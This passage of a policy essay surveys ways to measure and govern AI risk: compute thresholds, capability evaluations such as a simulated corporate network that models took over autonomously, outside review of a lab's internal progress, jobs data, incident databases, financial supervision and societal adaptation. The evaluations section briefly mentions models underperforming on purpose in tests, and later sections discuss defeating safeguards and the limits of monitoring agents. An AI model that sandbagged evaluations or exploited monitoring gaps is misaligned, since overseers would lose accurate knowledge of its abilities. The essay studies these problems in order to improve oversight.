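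A regulator could lower the threshold to keep pace with improvements in efficiency, but then it would have to supervise more and more small developers. If it raised the threshold to spare them, it would miss models as capable as those it once examined. Heim and Koessler anticipated this dilemma, and they argue that the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency improves, because a society that gets better at handling attacks and failures can live with more capable models. They criticise the EU's rule for updating its threshold because it leaves this out. A regulator that took their advice would need regular information about how well a country's institutions were coping, which testing models would not provide.

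The United States has revoked the executive order that set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California uses the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. By Kaplan's account, then, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not be frontier models under Californian law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold.

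None of these thresholds counts inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* found this omission in the EU's Act, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and California's threshold, which the paper does not cover, has it too. Yet a developer can improve a modest model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. The paper suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ with these methods, though the figures are illustrative, not measured.

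Regulating inference would be harder than regulating training. *Beyond Training* describes twenty possible mechanisms. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

The leading labs have started to discuss a replacement for compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Using loss removes the step from compute to loss in Heim and Koessler's chain, the step that better algorithms keep changing. A staff member at the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*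 (2026), prefers loss to compute alone for much the same reason.

Kaplan sees some merit in a limit based on loss but objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit would push labs to do more of it. Compute also has the advantage that a cloud company can read it off a customer's bill, which it can't do with loss. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

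### What a capability evaluation can reveal

Once a regulator has chosen a model, an evaluation can reveal abilities that have had no visible effect on society. A recent example is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

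Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Crime statistics could not have revealed this, because they count only attacks that have happened and been noticed. They would be the same whether a model was unable to break into such a network or was able to but nobody had yet asked it to. Even if attacks increased, the totals would not identify the model responsible.

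The result is weaker evidence of the danger to a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore measured what the model might do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards and met no resistance.

Evaluations are generally better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the tester worded the task badly or gave the model too little time. A company can pick the tests that make its model look safest, and a model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure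 as they grew. This is a serious problem for developers who justify a release by showing that a model falls short of some dangerous level, because a test that every new model passes can't show that. The institute can no longer use Zero Energy to measure how much further GPT-6.2 Astra could go.

### Overseeing the developer

Tests of released models also miss what a company does with models it keeps to itself. One response is to oversee the developer. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, advised against relying on general company features such as headcount to decide which developers to cover, since a small firm can build a powerful model. It preferred compute in combination with other measures. California's law uses both kinds of criterion, defining frontier models by compute and placing extra duties, including publishing a safety framework,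 on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents inside the company, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the proposal came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A company's total compute may thus remain informative even if the size of one training run has become less so.

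Like society-wide indicators, these measures track an institution over time and can change without any single model crossing a threshold. But the institution is one company, which a regulator can question. That company also collects the figures, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows why outside access matters. In February, Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

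METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

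Much of this was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

The study also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the confidential text that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found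 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, pointing more to the models it expected to build than to those it had observed.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since Pachocki acknowledged a similar downside to publishing OpenAI's loss figures, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the case. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether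 its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

A government could insist on seeing more than Anthropic chose to publish. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand documents from developers. *Beyond Training* cites legal work finding that the AI Act covers most systems a company uses only internally, although regulators have yet to work out what the Act requires once such a system is running.

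## What society-wide indicators have shown and who could act on them

A society-wide indicator is useful only if it detects a real change, someone can attribute that change to AI, the figures arrive in time, and someone has the power to act on them. Existing indicators tend to do well on one or two of these conditions and badly on the others. For example, an official who sees graduate hiring fall may not know whether AI is the reason.

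### Jobs and wages

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. According to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), the company has Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. It then matches each work conversation to the occupation that usually performs the task. From these matches it estimates each occupation's "observed exposure", the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude.

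For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which can detect sudden changes. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic publishes the data much more slowly than it collects them, and in mid-November its public dashboard still showed an update date of 26 June.

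The June edition also measured how much people leave to the model, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track. Someone writing a blog post in the ordinary chat product typically had 13 exchanges with Claude. In Claude Code, which is built for programmers, the typical user gave one instruction. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

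These are the habits and opinions of one company's regular customers. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30 percent of respondents but hold 4 percent of American jobs, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. A clerk whose employer replaced her with another company's model would not appear in the data. Even among Claude's users, a rise in accounting conversations could mean that accountants were getting more done or that firms were employing fewer of them. In March Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was shifting from the chat website to more automated workflows, so a fall in coding chats need not mean that AI was writing less code.

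Official employment statistics cover nearly everyone, but they don't record why an employer didn't hire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

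The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If assumed growth since 2019 were half a percentage point a year faster, the benchmark would be about 1.2 million jobs higher after seven years, and the shortfall would be about 2.7 million. If it were half a point slower, the shortfall would be under half a million. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, gives a figure twice as large as the 1.5 million. It extends the 2015–19 trend of 1.9 percent a year, which leaves out the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. The choice of trend explains only part of the difference. Levanon's figures imply a benchmark of about 37 million jobs, against 33.4 million in the November estimate, so they evidently cover a wider group of workers.

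Attributing the shortfall to AI is harder still. According to the November report, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Few employers can have replaced staff with a chatbot that quickly, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI has added to it since.

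Comparisons between industries are more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) fit this pattern, with people at 58 companies that use Claude describing few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviewees were in a position to know why their companies had hired fewer people, but companies that pay for Claude are not a random sample of employers.

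In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, used the Economic Index to divide 321 occupations into those with high and low exposure to AI, and compared changes in the two groups' jobs and pay between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, and the lowest earners lost most. If this is right, an indicator that counted only jobs would have missed the main effect so far.

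Edlich and Slok's result doesn't refute the estimate of missing jobs. Their method subtracts any change shared by all occupations in a given year, so a general slowdown in hiring wouldn't show up in the result even if AI had caused it. The missing-jobs method has the opposite fault, because it combines the effects of every cause of a slowdown. Edlich and Slok's data also stop in 2025.

More than three years after white-collar employment began to fall, economists can't say how much of the fall AI caused. That matters less for some remedies than for others. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in care, education and public services. Those jobs would help unemployed graduates whether or not AI had put them out of work. But a government that wanted to tax or restrict automation would need much better evidence about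 the cause.

### Incidents, conversations and company reports

Harm is much easier to attribute to AI with incident databases than with employment figures, because each entry concerns a particular event and usually a known system. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates much of this work. It scans news from around the world, uses language models to pick out events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so, and merges articles about the same event.

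The totals are harder to interpret because they depend partly on news coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity gets more coverage than a benefits system that wrongly turns down poor applicants in a country with few reporters. The totals can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it, or because editors have become more interested. Diffuse harm may never enter the database, because newspapers have no event to report when, for example, ten thousand firms each hire one fewer graduate.

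Chat transcripts can reveal harm that neither the press nor the user has noticed. *Who's in Charge?* used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but so many people use AI that this rate could still affect a great many of them. Some users had Claude write whole series of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

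Users rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average, so a regulator who waited for complaints would miss many of them. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, but the model may have changed, or different people may have begun to leave feedback. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single transcript rarely shows what someone did next. Even with this limit, the developer can respond directly by retraining the model, which no employer or statistical office can do.

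Company reports are another possible source. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports had what they class as substantive disclosure, meaning that the company described how the risk could arise and what it was doing about it, for example by stating how much it had set aside to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act. Most of the other reports that mentioned AI as a risk only named an area of concern, such as regulation.

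The rise in mentions may therefore reflect what boards feel obliged to write about more than what their companies face. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise in the United States, where the share of companies mentioning AI at all in their annual filings went from 13 percent in 2020 to 51 percent in 2024. The British reports are nearly useless as a record of actual harm. The classifier tagged passages about past harm in seven of them, but when Jaworski and Sutton checked by hand, only four described a real incident.

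The reports contain more information about companies' dependence on AI suppliers. Microsoft was named as a supplier in 98 of the reports from 2025, about twice as many as Google, which ranked second. But only 19 percent of reports mentioned any supplier, too few to show how many companies would be in trouble if one model failed. A regulator could require companies to disclose their AI suppliers, and some financial regulators already collect similar information.

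### What financial regulators can see and do

The Financial Stability Board has asked its members to watch for several ways AI could endanger the financial system: dependence on a few suppliers, trading models that react alike, cyberattacks, and models whose errors banks can't detect. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these dangers and lacked common definitions and comparable data. The board can only make recommendations, so any action has to come from national and European authorities.

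The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, survey firms about their use of AI. In their 2024 survey, 75 percent of firms already used AI, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all those that firms named. These figures measure exposure, and supervisors can collect them before anything goes wrong. They are little help in predicting how firms would behave in a crisis, when firms using models from different suppliers might still sell the same assets at once. Supervisors can explore that with stress tests, in which firms estimate their losses in an imagined crisis.

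Supervisors also have unusually strong powers. They can order a bank to hold more capital, correct its controls or stop using a system. British regulators can set rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial sector. In November 2025 European supervisors put 19 technology companies under direct oversight on similar grounds, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supervisor who found that most lenders relied on two models could therefore intervene, whereas no labour ministry has comparable powers over the employers who have stopped hiring graduates.

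### Mehta's proposal for AI developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a version of these rules for AI developers. Labs and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator, who would pass each report to a group of specialists who had already prepared a response. The coordinator would also set safeguards in proportion to risk, as bank regulators set capital requirements.

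The central measure, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute here means effective training compute. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector. Two invented examples illustrate the formula, with compute also expressed as a fraction of the largest model's. A powerful model that a lab keeps confined might have compute of 1, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.05, for a score of 1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A weaker but widespread model with values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.162, more than three times as much, even though it would rank below the first model under a compute threshold.

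Because a lab can connect a confined model to other systems within days, Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach of any very capable model. Mehta suggests only that the minimum should be small, but its exact value can change how models rank. At 0.2, the confined model would score 0.18 and overtake the widespread one. Two further measures would adjust the safeguards. One counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. The other records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

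Each of the three measures describes a single model. The proposal becomes macroprudential, or aimed at the whole sector, when the coordinator combines the results. If the leading labs' combined score rose quickly, requirements would tighten for all of them, much as regulators raise banks' capital buffers during a lending boom. The coordinator would also look for shared weaknesses that no lab could easily see from its own records, such as one trick that defeats the safeguards of two labs' models in the same period.

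The plan covers only systems that labs use internally, at least at first. Mehta chose them because labs often deploy their most capable models internally before release, and few rules apply to that use. The plan would therefore mostly exclude the widely used model in the example, along with unemployment, public trust and everything else that Kasirzadeh wants to monitor. Nobody has tested the plan, and Mehta proposes to begin with voluntary exercises because neither of the two American agencies he has in mind can compel labs to report incidents.

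Mehta acknowledges four limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but they have no equivalent for AI capability. Markets don't continually reprice a lab's risk as they do a bank's. AI capabilities can change within weeks, whereas credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank in a panic, but nobody has an emergency remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. Mehta also considers the objection that his ratios and tiers could create a false sense of security, and replies that pilots would calibrate them before anyone relied on them. That is a good reason to run a pilot, but regulators could not yet use the scores to decide what a lab may do.

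*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts from the absence of an emergency remedy. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a large number of AI agents built on the same underlying model. The agents' separate mistakes tend to average out as their number grows, but a fault in the shared model affects all of them. A simple version of the argument uses variance, a measure of how widely losses vary. If each agent's losses have an independent part with variance *s*² and a shared part with variance *c*², the average loss across *n* agents has variance *c*² + *s*²/*n*, so adding agents reduces only the *s*²/*n* term.

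Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In their model, the chance of eventual disaster depends only on how often irreversible harmful acts occur, so no policy for watching the agents and intervening as they run can change it. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the harmful act, which makes the conclusion almost inevitable, because a warning comes too late and nobody can undo the damage. The assumption fails where a bank can hold an agent's payment until an employee approves it. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on indicators for sudden, permanent harms, but a much weaker argument against relying on them for a slow decline in hiring.

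Their main remedy is to limit shared dependence on any one model before something goes wrong. To do this, a government would first have to find out which institutions depend on which models. It would therefore need a society-wide indicator of exposure, like the British survey, rather than one of harm.

### Strengthening society instead

Some researchers would put more effort into making society harder to damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that restrictions on models weaken as capabilities get cheaper to build. They propose acting at three later points. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that it does no initial harm, or remedy the harm afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these steps might be criminal penalties for the attackers, better-protected control systems, and backup generators in hospitals.

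Adaptation doesn't require a perfect test of a model or proof that AI caused a particular loss. A backup generator works no matter who cut the power. Adaptation also gives the people who read the indicators a way to act on them. A health ministry can check whether its hospitals could function for a week without their computers, even though it can't order a developer to retrain a model. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could overwhelm a society before it had time to adapt.

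The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, published in 2025, turns this idea into indicators. It draws on research on natural disasters, and its indicators cover a country's vulnerability to an AI risk, its ability to cope with the immediate damage, and its ability to adapt over the longer term. Two countries could face very different risks from the same model. Heim and Koessler's approach to updating compute thresholds would need this kind of information. The framework is still a method for choosing indicators and has not reported results, and nobody has shown that countries with high scores suffer less harm from AI.

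Money may be the greater obstacle. A company that protects its own network also protects its customers and suppliers, who pay nothing for it, so it tends to spend less than would be best for everyone. Nagaraj and Lee's model has the same shortfall in preventive measures, and it grows with the harm that one firm's failure can pass on to others. Governments can make up the difference through subsidies or legal duties, but a minister who pays for backup systems has to defend the cost today and can seldom point to a disaster that the systems prevented. Research is easier to fund. The UK AI Security Institute's societal resilience team sponsored Jaworski and Sutton's study of annual reports, which found that 80 percent of the 2025 reports from power companies in the study did not mention AI as a risk. The study cost far less than protecting those companies would.
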